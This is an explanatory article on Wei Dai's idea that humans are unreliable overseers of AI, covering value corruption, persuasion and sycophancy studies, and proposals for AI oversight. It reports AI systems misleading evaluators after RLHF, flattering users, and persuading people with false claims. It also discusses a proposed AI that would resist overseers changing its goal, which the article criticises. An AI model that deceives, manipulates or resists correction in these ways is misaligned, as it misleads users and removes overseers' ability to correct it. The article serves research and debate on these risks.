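# Wei Dai on human safety problems and humans as unreliable overseers of AI

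## Why Wei Dai says humans have safety problems too

A human safety problem is a failure in people that corresponds to a known safety failure in AI systems, such as bad judgment in an unfamiliar situation. The term comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, in 1998 and has long written about AI risk and philosophy on the forum LessWrong. Dai set out the idea in two short posts in December 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. He returned to it in 2021 in *Morality is Scary*, which adds the bleak view that morality is a product of contests for status. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* topic page lists all three posts. They all claim that an AI that faithfully serves people, or learns from them, may still produce a bad future because people are not safe either.

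Much research on AI safety aims at alignment, which here means building a system that tries to do what its user or operator wants. For example, an assistant told to empty a crowded inbox should answer or file the messages. Deleting them all would follow the instruction literally but wouldn't be what the user wanted. Dai supposes that a system does understand what the user wants and tries to do it, and asks what else could go wrong.

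Wei Dai's argument uses two kinds of failure from machine learning. A distributional shift is a change from the situations a system was trained on to unfamiliar ones, where it may fail. The standard example, repeated in Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, is a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office. An adversarial example is an input found or built to make a system give a wrong answer. For instance, a few stickers that a driver would ignore can make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The robot's new setting is a matter of chance, but the stickers come from a search for weaknesses, which can find failures that would never occur under ordinary conditions.

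### From machines to people

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had given the field a list of five practical research problems behind accidents with machine-learning systems. Dai's step was to look for the same sort of problem in people. Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Systems that learn from examples tend to fail on inputs far from their training, and on inputs that someone has searched out to mislead them.
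2. Evolution and upbringing formed human values within a narrow range of situations, and no careful designer checked the result.
3. Human judgment about what is good therefore probably fails outside that range too.
4. So an AI that does what people want, or learns its goals from what they approve, is only as safe as their judgment in the situations it brings about. A powerful AI will bring about situations that nobody has met before.

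Nobody in the debate disputes that learned systems fail in this way, so the argument depends on the comparison with humans. Dai defended it by describing a human as a form of machine intelligence, built at least partly from modules that resemble machine-learning ones, with little foresight in the "design". He saw no reason to expect human values to be an exception. In a harsher version, preserved on Issawiki, he described a person as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands", confused about its own values and safe only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

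An AI that asks before taking a strange action still has to present the strange case to its overseer, the human whose judgments train or direct it. The overseer's answer may be worthless in such a case, and the question might even change the overseer's values. A corrigible AI, one that readily accepts correction and helps its overseers stay in control, would accept a bad correction as readily as a good one. This is part of why Dai thought that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety.

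Value corruption is a change in a person's values that the person would reject on careful reflection, and an AI might cause it by accident or on purpose. Value drift is gradual change that nobody intends and that careful reasoning does not guide. A change in values is not harmful in itself. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, wrote in *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018) that drift in the literal sense can be good or bad, and that he expected and wanted his own stated preferences to change as he learned more. A definition of corruption therefore needs a test other than whether values have changed. The definition above uses reflection, and whether that is an adequate test is discussed below.

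The comparison with machine learning made Dai much more pessimistic about how often human judgment fails. He came to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of the possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour all around it. Previously, he had thought of people as having something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare edge cases.

These two pictures call for different precautions. If human judgment is like a program with a few bugs, years of good performance are a reason to trust it, and people can fix the faults as they appear. If good judgment is an island, a long good record shows only that people have mostly stayed in conditions where their judgment works, and rapid technological change could take everyone out of those conditions at once. Dai argued for the island picture by analogy and offered no measurements. He has since said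 that he would love to see research giving empirical evidence of how much of a problem this is.

### The game with creatures in it

Dai had described moral and philosophical reflection as one of the safety mechanisms built into humans. A commenter on *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* felt that reflection is instead the dangerous part, and that low-level instinct keeps it in check. A grand theory of society may call for killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while people feel instinctively that killing so many is wrong. Twentieth-century history lends weight to this objection.

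Dai answered that gut instincts come from a very narrow set of data, and he offered a hypothetical case to test them. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient artificial creatures. Dai asked several questions about what the player may do. May the player switch the game off? Does it help to save the game first, and does it matter whether the player means to resume it? If saving is impossible, is it enough that a pseudorandom seed (a number from which the computer can regenerate the same run) would recreate the creatures, even if nobody plans to use it? What if many other copies of the game, with the same creatures, are running elsewhere in the galaxy? What if two identical copies are running on one machine and the player deletes one? Does the player owe the creatures protection from suffering, or happier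 lives than they would "naturally" have?

Leaving the game running is not a safe default either, because if switching it off is permissible, keeping it on may waste a lot of resources that could create more value elsewhere.

Another commenter tried to answer with a principle from Scott Aaronson's essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, which holds that the great wrong is to destroy something unique beyond recovery. This principle gives fairly definite answers except about the seed. The player may switch the game off only after saving it, and only if there is some chance of resuming it. Identical copies are expendable if something unique needs the resources.

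Dai then offered a counterexample to the principle. Two isolated computers make up the whole universe, and each holds one creature. One creature can get a small reward by pressing a button that blows up the other computer. It never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses no irreplaceable store of experience by pressing, and the principle permits it to press. In a variant, the creature with the button can read the other's experiences, and the other is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Under the principle, it should now not press, because it would lose that information, and the suffering is given no weight. Dai thought that the creatures' experiences had to matter, so switching off the original game might be acceptable only if more bad than good lay ahead for them. He added that he was really unsure. The other commenter replied that the principle was meant only to make sense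 in a variety of real-life cases, not to hold in all imaginable ones.

That reply fits Dai's thesis rather well, since it describes a rule that works in familiar cases and gives odd results elsewhere. The thought experiment mainly weakens trust in instinct, because hardly anyone has an instinct about pseudorandom seeds. It gives less support to the idea of bad behaviour all around the island, because people can notice when they have no gut feeling, whereas the classifier confidently reports a speed limit when shown the stickered sign. The exchange also weakens trust in reflection, as two thoughtful people could not agree on the first question. Dai granted that reflection goes wrong pretty often and saw no remedy except learning to do it better. He later suggested using instinct and explicit reasoning as safety checks on each other.

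### Whether people can notice their own failures

Shah doubted the analogy for a related reason. He expected quick, intuitive value judgments to be "horribly wrong" outside present environments. But he thought that humans, unlike image classifiers, can also reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know and don't know, which should help them detect when they face an adversarial example.

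Dai answered that explicit reasoning has its own weak spots, because some wrong arguments are extremely persuasive. Given enough time and friendly people to talk to, explicit reasoning might eventually converge on correct judgments. But it can be wrong very often in the short or even medium run, and perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it would ever get there. Intuition and reasoning do provide a check on each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. This check fails when both err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or when a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Even when the check works, it is unclear how a person confused about their own values should safely proceed.

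Dai acknowledged that the cross-check may often be good enough to stop other humans from exploiting such weaknesses, though he listed Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases where it failed. He did not expect the cross-check to work against a far more powerful search for ways to persuade people.

Shah agreed on balance that such arguments probably exist, but had one reservation. Explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments very far from the one in which humans evolved, whereas adversarial examples defeat image classifiers very close to their training data. For example, people evolved as foragers but learned to do orbital mechanics. This seems to be the best point against the island picture. Still, success in physics is limited evidence about moral reasoning, because failed experiments correct bad arguments in physics and nothing similar corrects a moral argument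 about game creatures.

The two also discussed whether machine learning had tried such cross-checks. Shah recalled that an adversarial example built for one deep-learning model tends to fool others with different architectures, so combining several models mostly does not help. Methods of a quite different type looked somewhat more robust. If people share weaknesses the way deep-learning models do, consulting more people would add little protection against an argument that works on human minds in general.

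### What the analogy adds

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* who was then developing a scheme for training AI with human overseers, questioned how much the analogy added. Everyone accepts that people behave badly on some inputs, by the standard of what they would endorse on reflection, and he asked what the analogy contained beyond that. The details of the problem and the possible solutions both looked to him quite different from those for security holes in machine-learning systems.

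Dai replied that his point was how much to distrust human judgment. The analogy had persuaded him to trust it much less, and to expect the problem to be much harder to solve or avoid. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, agreed that people's judgment might fail critically outside the range of what they can comprehend, and called this a special case of the "corrupt states" in her own work. Christiano agreed that deliberating correctly is hard, and much harder than manipulating someone's values. He saw the remaining disagreement as a mild, quantitative one about how important and how tractable the various problems are.

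Christiano seems right about solutions, because an engineer can retrain a classifier a million times on the images that fooled it, and nobody can do that to a person. The similarity between AI systems and humans is also poor evidence of how common human failures are. The analogy is more useful for finding those failures. Another commenter thought the framing productive because researchers could go through lists of known AI failures and look for the human version of each. Issawiki has a short table of this kind, labelled speculative, which pairs reward hacking (scoring well on the measure of success while missing its purpose) with drug addiction.

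A commenter on *Two Neglected Problems* raised a deeper objection by asking how a person's values could be wrong. A classifier errs when its label differs from what is really on the sign, but the commenter argued that values have no such outside standard, because for the purposes of alignment they are the standard. Faced with two completely alien situations, the commenter expected to be indifferent between them, and thought any later preference would come from learning new facts. If someone's values did rank the two at random, the commenter asked, by what measure would the ranking be mistaken?

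Dai admitted he had no formal answer, but his intuition was that some values are more arbitrary than others. Values about familiar situations that a person learned as a child, or values with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the person's brain. Values randomly extrapolated to alien situations seem more like the one caused by the cosmic ray, and it does not seem right to treat them as the person's "real values" and maximize them. Philosophical reasoning might show how to extend the less arbitrary values, or whether there is an objective morality that settles the matter.

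Dai partly conceded the point about indifference. He allowed that values may apply only to a person's mental models of the world, rather than to the world directly, so that in a sufficiently alien situation the modelling breaks down and the person makes no evaluation. But people would still be vulnerable, because something could also fool the modelling. Dai's example was that many ineffective charities might be adversarial examples against the part of the brain that judges how much one's actions help others.

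A third commenter argued that if people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, their complete values were immune all along. But people may recognize a mistake only after it has done harm, as when a gambler sees it clearly the next morning, with the money already lost. A person's values can therefore fail by that person's own standard, provided the standard is what they would accept after careful reflection. This reply depends on reflection being trustworthy, which the commenter who discussed gut instincts denied.

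### Why so few people worked on it

Under *Two Neglected Problems*, Dai asked AI safety researchers why he seemed to be the first to publicize such an obvious parallel. Earlier, quieter attempts to raise it had mostly gone unanswered. He listed possible explanations, including a narrow technical focus, fear of bad publicity and too much optimism about solving AI safety.

Shah had already discussed distributional shift in connection with human values before Dai's posts appeared, and had been applying the concept to many things since about May 2018. Few people had written any of this down. Shah admitted that he had focused narrowly as a newcomer, and said that papers on the topic felt harder to publish. He also described a general strategy in the field: if researchers improve safety in step with the abilities of AI systems, they can leave this problem for later. Dai thought that even then somebody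 should acknowledge that the problem exists and will need solving. Shah agreed, and suggested that silence was a weak sign of assent, since people who agree with a post usually don't comment.

Christiano's reason was comparative advantage. He was one of the main people pushing what he considered the most plausible approach to intent alignment (getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants), and he had built up intuitions about it that were hard to pass on. Dai found this puzzling as a general rule, because it might excuse almost everyone qualified to work on human safety problems. The reason makes sense for one person, but if everyone in a small field followed it, no one would work on the problem.

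Seven years later, Dai offered a broader explanation for the neglect in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed while the problem looks unsolved. They may well allow deployment despite illegible problems, which are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai noted that legibility is a spectrum. Researchers and funders are also likely to overlook the problems that leaders miss, so those problems get neglected.

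Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle that would have made leaders delay deploying very powerful AI, so deployment comes sooner and leaves less time for the illegible problems. Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk, and that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. His list *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, published the same month, includes distributional shift in humans, corruption by power and the manipulation of humans by AI.

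The 2018 replies only partly fit this explanation. Shah and Christiano understood the problem at once but had other priorities, so obscurity was not the main obstacle, at least among specialists. The explanation may apply better to company leaders and governments. Dai also raised a counterargument, which he attributed to Christiano, that solving a more legible problem can be a prerequisite for solving a less legible one. On this view, work on aligning current models builds the skills for aligning much stronger ones. Dai answered that there may be even less legible problems, which would be safer and more valuable to work on.

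A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* disputed the premise that leaders stop when they can see an unsolved problem. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in a series of posts, and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. One contract doesn't settle how leaders would treat a graver danger, but it is evidence against the premise. The commenter also worried that Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems. Dai came to think that it might be most useful to explain a more general point to decision-makers: there are probably safety problems they cannot see, and it is very risky to judge an AI ready for deployment by the visible ones alone.

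## How AI could corrupt human values, by accident or on purpose

*Two Neglected Problems* begins with an AI that sincerely tries to help its users but accidentally corrupts their values. Dai described four ways this could happen, then turned to AIs that corrupt people's values on purpose.

### Corruption by accident

AI could give people new powers, or change their circumstances, faster than they can mature morally. Their existing values might then not apply, or might give answers little better than chance. For example, a player who finds creatures living in a computer game would have complete power over a new kind of being but no settled view of what anyone owes it.

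AI could also create options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, such as stronger versions of today's addictive video games and social media. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah gave the example of a "hedonic paradise" where everyone is on recreational drugs without side effects all the time. People there would be unlikely to check whether this was what they had wanted, since they would never have a sober moment in which to regret it.

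An AI could also corrupt human values by trying to find out what people most want. Suppose someone judges 999 out of every 1,000 options correctly and absurdly overrates the other one. A friend who suggests a few options at random will rarely suggest the overrated one, but an AI that examines all 1,000 and recommends whichever the person would like best will choose it every time. The AI is in effect searching for adversarial examples, and a more thorough search makes the problem worse.

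Flattery by chatbots looks like an early, mild case of AI corrupting human values. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the advice of 11 AI models with human advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

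They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up one version to be sycophantic (to agree and flatter too much) and another not to be. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The comparison is with a more critical chatbot, so the figures don't show how either group would have felt without AI.

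Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted that chatbot more. A company that trains its models on users' approval will therefore tend to produce flattery without intending to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, who gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

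The last route Dai describes is through moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI might produce them at a user's request or in a sincere effort to help. If the user asked for the argument and the AI has no reason to think it is wrong, neither would see anything to guard against.

Dai acknowledged that new addictions and other disruptive technologies would appear even without AI. He worried that AI would by default speed up their invention more than it would speed up learning how to handle them safely.

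### Asking without influencing

The commenter who had asked how a person's values could be wrong also objected that if Dai had thought of the problem, a much smarter AI would presumably think of it too, and an AI aligned with Dai would try hard to avoid it.

Dai answered that many users are less worried about value corruption than he is, and under some alignment schemes their AIs would share that lack of concern. Even an AI that did care would meet many choices that it couldn't settle from what it knew of its user's values, and it might not know how to ask the user without corrupting the answer. If it were very cautious, it might be paralysed or make many poor decisions because they seemed safe, but if it weren't cautious enough, it might corrupt the user while trying hard not to.

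The commenter saw this as a lack of knowledge, and thought the user's existing values could determine how long to wait for more information. That works when the missing information is about the world, but if it is about what the user values, the AI has to get it from the user, and the way it asks can change what it finds.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came close to testing this. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to fill in a standard questionnaire about their own values. Some participants first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any value, and the instructions named no values. A control group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations instead.

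People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight than the control group to personal concerns, especially their own success and power, and less to tradition and the welfare of others. The shift was small to medium (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). All three chatbots shifted people's values in much the same direction, and people's opinions of the chatbot did not predict the size of the shift. The difference had almost vanished by the next task, which involved no AI.

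With roughly 50 people in each group, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and a shift that fades within one task isn't a lasting change of values. But an AI that asks what its user wants will act on the answer it gets at the time, and a temporary shift is enough to distort that answer. If the decision is irreversible, it doesn't help that the user's values soon recover.

### Progress that is easy to check

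In the last of the *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, Dai suggested that several approaches to alignment would favour intellectual work on problems low in the polynomial hierarchy, which classifies problems by computational difficulty. If philosophy is high in the hierarchy or outside it, AI could increase people's power much faster than their understanding of how to use it.

Chess illustrates the hierarchy. To show that White can checkmate in one move, you only have to point to the move, and anyone can check it. Mate in two means there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a second move that gives checkmate. Each extra move adds another "for every" and another "there is". On an ordinary board a computer can try every possibility, but as the board grows, there are soon too many to try.

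In general, a problem is at level *k* if a "yes" answer has this form, with *k* alternating claims:

there is a *y*₁ such that for every *y*₂ there is a *y*₃ … such that *R*(*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ) holds.

Here *x* is the question, each *y* is reasonably short, and *R* is a test that a computer can carry out quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. At level one, an answer may be hard to find but is easy to check. At higher levels, even checking an answer is hard. Problems with no fixed limit on the number of alternations, such as deciding who wins certain games of any length, probably lie outside the hierarchy.

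Dai offered this as a brief analogy. The likely mechanism is that human overseers can reward only what they can evaluate, so training works best where good answers are easy to recognize. Philosophical claims are rarely easy to evaluate. A moral principle has to survive every counterexample, but each counterexample may have a rebuttal, and there is no agreed stopping point. The argument over Scott Aaronson's principle and the two isolated computers followed this pattern and ended without agreement.

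To show why the imbalance matters, Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons. Someone creates an aligned AI that is extremely good at developing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had such weapons. But if more than one nation has access to the AI, and it serves whoever is using it, the weapons will arrive sooner relative to every other kind of progress, and everyone will be worse off than if there were no AI. Dai accepted that aligned AI might still be far better than a world with only unaligned AI.

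A commenter asked whether such an AI would soon acquire the missing abilities to serve its user better. Dai agreed that this was one possible solution. Another was for an AI especially good at coordinating to agree with other AIs in advance not to develop the weapons, though he wondered whether users could override the agreement. If everything else failed, the only way to avoid the imbalance might be to stop developing AI.

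Events in 2026 fit the first half of Dai's prediction. AI systems proved major theorems that year, many with proofs that a computer could check line by line. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is a standard level-one problem, because any proposed proof is easy to check. The theorems are weaker evidence about alignment methods, since a proof checker can reward a system whatever the system is trying to do.

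The other half, that philosophy will lag behind, is harder to test because there is no agreed measure of philosophical progress. Shah expected AI systems to become better than humans at philosophy at some point, but humans would still need a way to tell when that had happened. People's readiness to accept an AI's moral reasoning is a poor guide. In the experiment in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), moral recommendations from an AI had about as much influence as human social pressure when they came with reasons, and less when they didn't. This is evidence that the reasons persuaded people, but it doesn't show whether the reasons were good.

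### Why attack may be easier than defence

The second problem Dai considered neglected is the deliberate corruption of human values. He expected a world with many AIs, some unaligned and others aligned to different owners. Each owner would have a strong incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in a direction convenient to the owner, even if those people lost more than the owner gained.

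He thought the attacker would have an advantage because success is easy to measure. The attacker only has to check whether the targets have accepted the new values or started acting in ways that benefit the attacker, and an AI can learn from that signal. A defending AI has to separate manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to define the difference. Cutting a person off from all outside contact would work, but that would have to include other people, who might be passing on what an AI had told them, and it would badly damage the person's own moral development.

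Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a small version of such an attacker. In their three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a separate model to predict changes of opinion. The persuading AI could then draft at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect.

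For the freely available models in the experiment, this selection added 2.3 percentage points to the average change of opinion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It also raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. With the most persuasive combination of methods, nearly 30% of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The researchers selected for changes of opinion, a measure that did not penalize false claims.

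*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and compared AI with human persuaders, who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, so it probably came from the number of claims the AI could make. People were poor at defending themselves against this persuasion. Their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had heard (a correlation of 0.05).

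None of these people had an AI of their own to help them, and some defences look feasible. In the 2025 experiments, an AI with web search rated the accuracy of claims much as professional fact-checkers did (correlation 0.84). *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories but also out of them, and that large changes of belief were more common when it was debunking. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at spreading them, though this helps only if whoever controls the AI wants it to be accurate.

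These results are encouraging about factual manipulation. Dai's problem is harder, because someone can shift a person's values by carefully choosing which true facts to present, or by making a moral argument that no fact-checker could mark as false.

### Who can afford to stop listening

Dai saw another imbalance, between people with simple, fixed values and people whose values are complicated and uncertain. Someone who cares only about the glory of their god, or about making the universe as complex as possible, sees no need for moral development, so they can tell their AI to block any message that might change their mind. Dai said he couldn't do the same, because some of those messages might contain arguments he needed to hear.

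He also admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same to him. This makes the danger harder to contain, because each side will think the other's values are mistaken, and so even someone who worries about value corruption can find a reason to practise it.

Shah asked why value corruption deserved special attention. He saw it as one case of the general danger that competing superintelligent AIs could do terrible things even if each was aligned with its owner, much as nations today could fight a nuclear war. He preferred to avoid that situation in the first place, though he conceded this seemed very hard.

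Dai agreed that there might be a general solution. AIs might become very good at cooperating, and perhaps even merge verifiably into one system that serves all their owners. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect each side's strength beforehand, since a side that expects to win the struggle over values has no reason to accept an equal share. Dai thought that people with a proper degree of moral uncertainty would by default be the weaker side. A merger could therefore end the conflict and still leave most of the future to people who had stopped listening to other views.

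Shah is right that value corruption belongs to a larger class of conflicts, and a general solution would prevent much of the damage. But Dai's reply gives a reason to study value corruption separately, because a peace that is fair about territory or weapons may be unfair about values. Christiano's later plan to separate deliberation from competition addresses the same problem.

### From a changed opinion to a corrupted value

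Most of the experiments measured opinions about particular policies or disputes. Rahman and colleagues point out that values are more general and help people settle conflicts across many situations. Someone can change their mind about a tax without caring less about fairness. Even a real change of values counts as corruption only if the person would reject it on careful reflection.

Changes of opinion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting shift of about two points from a single chat, typically about 14 minutes long, is still notable, and nobody knows what years of daily conversation would do.

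The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In the same project, an AI told to raise money for Save the Children persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more out of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect on a new donation decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser, another person, or nobody. They rated the AI as more rational and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. The two studies' results may differ because an adviser, unlike the fundraising AI, has no particular donation to aim for.

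In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. For acts where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. For acts where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

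The sample was small, and only 26 people had any rating low enough for the chatbot to push upward. The chatbot also always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat a test. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled out this drift as the explanation, but a larger replication would make the result much more secure. People can also change their verdict on a particular act without changing their values.

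Sharma and colleagues used a definition closer to Dai's. They asked, among other things, whether AI leads people to make inauthentic value judgments, meaning ones untrue to their own values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might, under unnoticed pressure from an AI, come to hold that economic needs should override its protection. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted view of reality appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. They detected no case in which a user's value judgment had actually been distorted.

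That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the method could detect such a case only if the user recognized the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Some users did express regret about actions, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then feeling that "it wasn't me". But a user whose values had been successfully corrupted would not see the change as harmful, and so would not report it.

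A better test would have to include the reflection that Dai's idea of corruption depends on. Researchers could tell participants how the chatbot had tried to influence them, give them the strongest opposing arguments and plenty of time, and then ask whether they stood by their new view. Costello and colleagues' corrections did something similar for factual beliefs, where the researchers knew which belief was false. With values, researchers would have to rely on the participants' own reflection, which might contain the same errors.

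## What AI designers could do about unreliable human overseers

Dai thought that AI designers have an obligation to avoid making human safety problems worse. Even an aligned AI could worsen them, and could lead to a worse future than if humans had become more intelligent themselves. Dai also saw an opportunity, because designers are building a mind from scratch. They could make AIs without the human weaknesses and transfer some power to them, or make AIs that strengthen people's existing safeguards, such as moral reflection.

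In either case designers need some source for their idea of good behaviour, and at present much of it comes from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and designers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this method on answers that are hard to check. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task, although nobody had tried to make the models deceptive.

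People with more time would probably have caught more of the errors. But people can also rate flattering answers more highly, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' 2026 experiments. Wen and colleagues could measure the damage only because their tasks had known right answers. Moral questions have no answer key, so a designer might see approval rise without being able to tell whether the answers were improving.

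### Learning from idealized humans

Dai proposed what he called a hybrid approach, in which real people would remain a source of information but idealized humans would have the final authority. Idealized humans are real or modelled people who reason in safe conditions and meet new experiences only when they are ready. Dai's example was a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, living among other people in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where no powerful outsider could manipulate it.

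Simulating such people would take far too much computing power, so the AI has to begin with something cheaper. The approach has four steps:

1. Designers give the AI a final goal that refers to what idealized humans would conclude after careful reflection.
2. They also give it a hint that real humans are good evidence of what those conclusions would be. The AI learns from real humans, for example by imitating them or inferring their values, but only as a means to its final goal.
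3. As the AI becomes more capable, it works out more of the idealized humans' conclusions for itself.
4. If real humans become corrupted, the AI stops relying on them and goes back to its final goal.

Dai wanted an AI to treat human opinions as evidence and to disregard them when they are unreliable, just as someone who wants to know the time ignores a clock after noticing that it has stopped. An AI whose only aim was to agree with people would have no reason to disregard such opinions.

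Shah first understood the proposal to mean that the AI would set real people's views aside once those views began to contradict each other a lot. Dai answered that this might be too late, because everyone could be corrupted in the same direction and still agree. He wanted the AI to start inferring the idealized humans' views as soon as it could. Until then, he thought it should protect itself against real humans, who might become corrupted at any time in ways it couldn't yet detect, and in particular resist any attempt they made to change its final goal.

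This is a serious drawback, because if the designers had described the idealized humans badly, the AI would resist the engineers who came to fix the mistake. When real people disagreed with its prediction of what idealized humans would say, the AI would also have trouble telling from the disagreement alone whether the people were corrupted or the prediction was wrong. The approach is therefore safe only if the designers get the final goal right before the AI becomes strong enough to defend it.

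The idealized humans might have faults of their own. One commenter noted that in practice they might be inaccurate predictions of human behaviour, or models that stay sane for only an hour of continuous operation. Outside their safe environment, they would be as vulnerable as anyone else. But they would be useful because they could work in settings where real people cannot, and if the first models were good enough, they might help to build more accurate ones. Christiano mentioned Vladimir Slepnev's point that idealized humans might conclude that they were probably in a simulation, and change their behaviour as a result. He also mentioned Dai's point that they might selfishly favour themselves over the real people they were supposed to represent.

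Shah's main objection was that he would often trust the people living through a situation more than idealized humans reasoning about it from afar. He gave an example from the blog Slate Star Codex. The writer Christopher Hitchens had considered waterboarding an acceptable method of interrogation, but he accepted an offer to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, but he learned something from the experience that he had not learned from descriptions. Shah added that by Dai's own reasoning, the real world would be a distributional shift for people who had lived only in a sheltered one.

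Christiano replied that idealized humans may choose any experience that they think would improve their views. Dai agreed, saying that idealized humans could undergo waterboarding after working out how to do it safely, whereas real people have to deal with strange new situations whether they are ready or not. Shah had thought that idealization was meant to keep people away from experiences that could corrupt them. He said this cleared things up and took back his statement about trusting real humans more.

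A smaller part of the worry remains, because people who are free to choose their experiences may avoid instructive ones. Shah observed that an idealized human might refuse to be waterboarded simply because it is horrible, even if the experience was important for deciding what to do on behalf of real people.

### Training the supervisors

Shah hoped to improve the real humans instead. If the people who supervise AI systems could learn not to have human safety problems, the technical work of alignment would become much easier. They might learn to be cautious over longer timescales and humbler about their factual and moral beliefs. Shah imagined that each AI would have one or more highly trained supervisors of its own. They wouldn't need to rule on every request, because the AI would learn their way of thinking. If someone asked it for a powerful new technology, it would consider whether humanity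 was ready before providing it.

Dai asked how anyone could train a person to withstand deliberate manipulation by an AI. Shah thought that good habits of reasoning would help somewhat, but said he had mostly not been thinking about such attacks. Dai also argued that careful supervisors would achieve little if other people could run AIs without them, so the supervisors and their AIs would have to act as a cabal that stopped everyone else. That much power carries a high risk of corrupting the people who hold it, and Dai doubted that any training could reliably prevent this. Shah agreed that the problem was potentially serious but wasn't sure it ruled out the approach.

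Training human overseers could plausibly make them slower to act and more willing to admit doubt, which would be useful. But it couldn't establish that their moral judgment was sound, because their instructors wouldn't have verified answers to moral questions either.

### The people who train an AI and the people it serves

Christiano thought the discussion was conflating two different jobs that humans do. He explained them using iterated amplification (IDA), his scheme for training AI.

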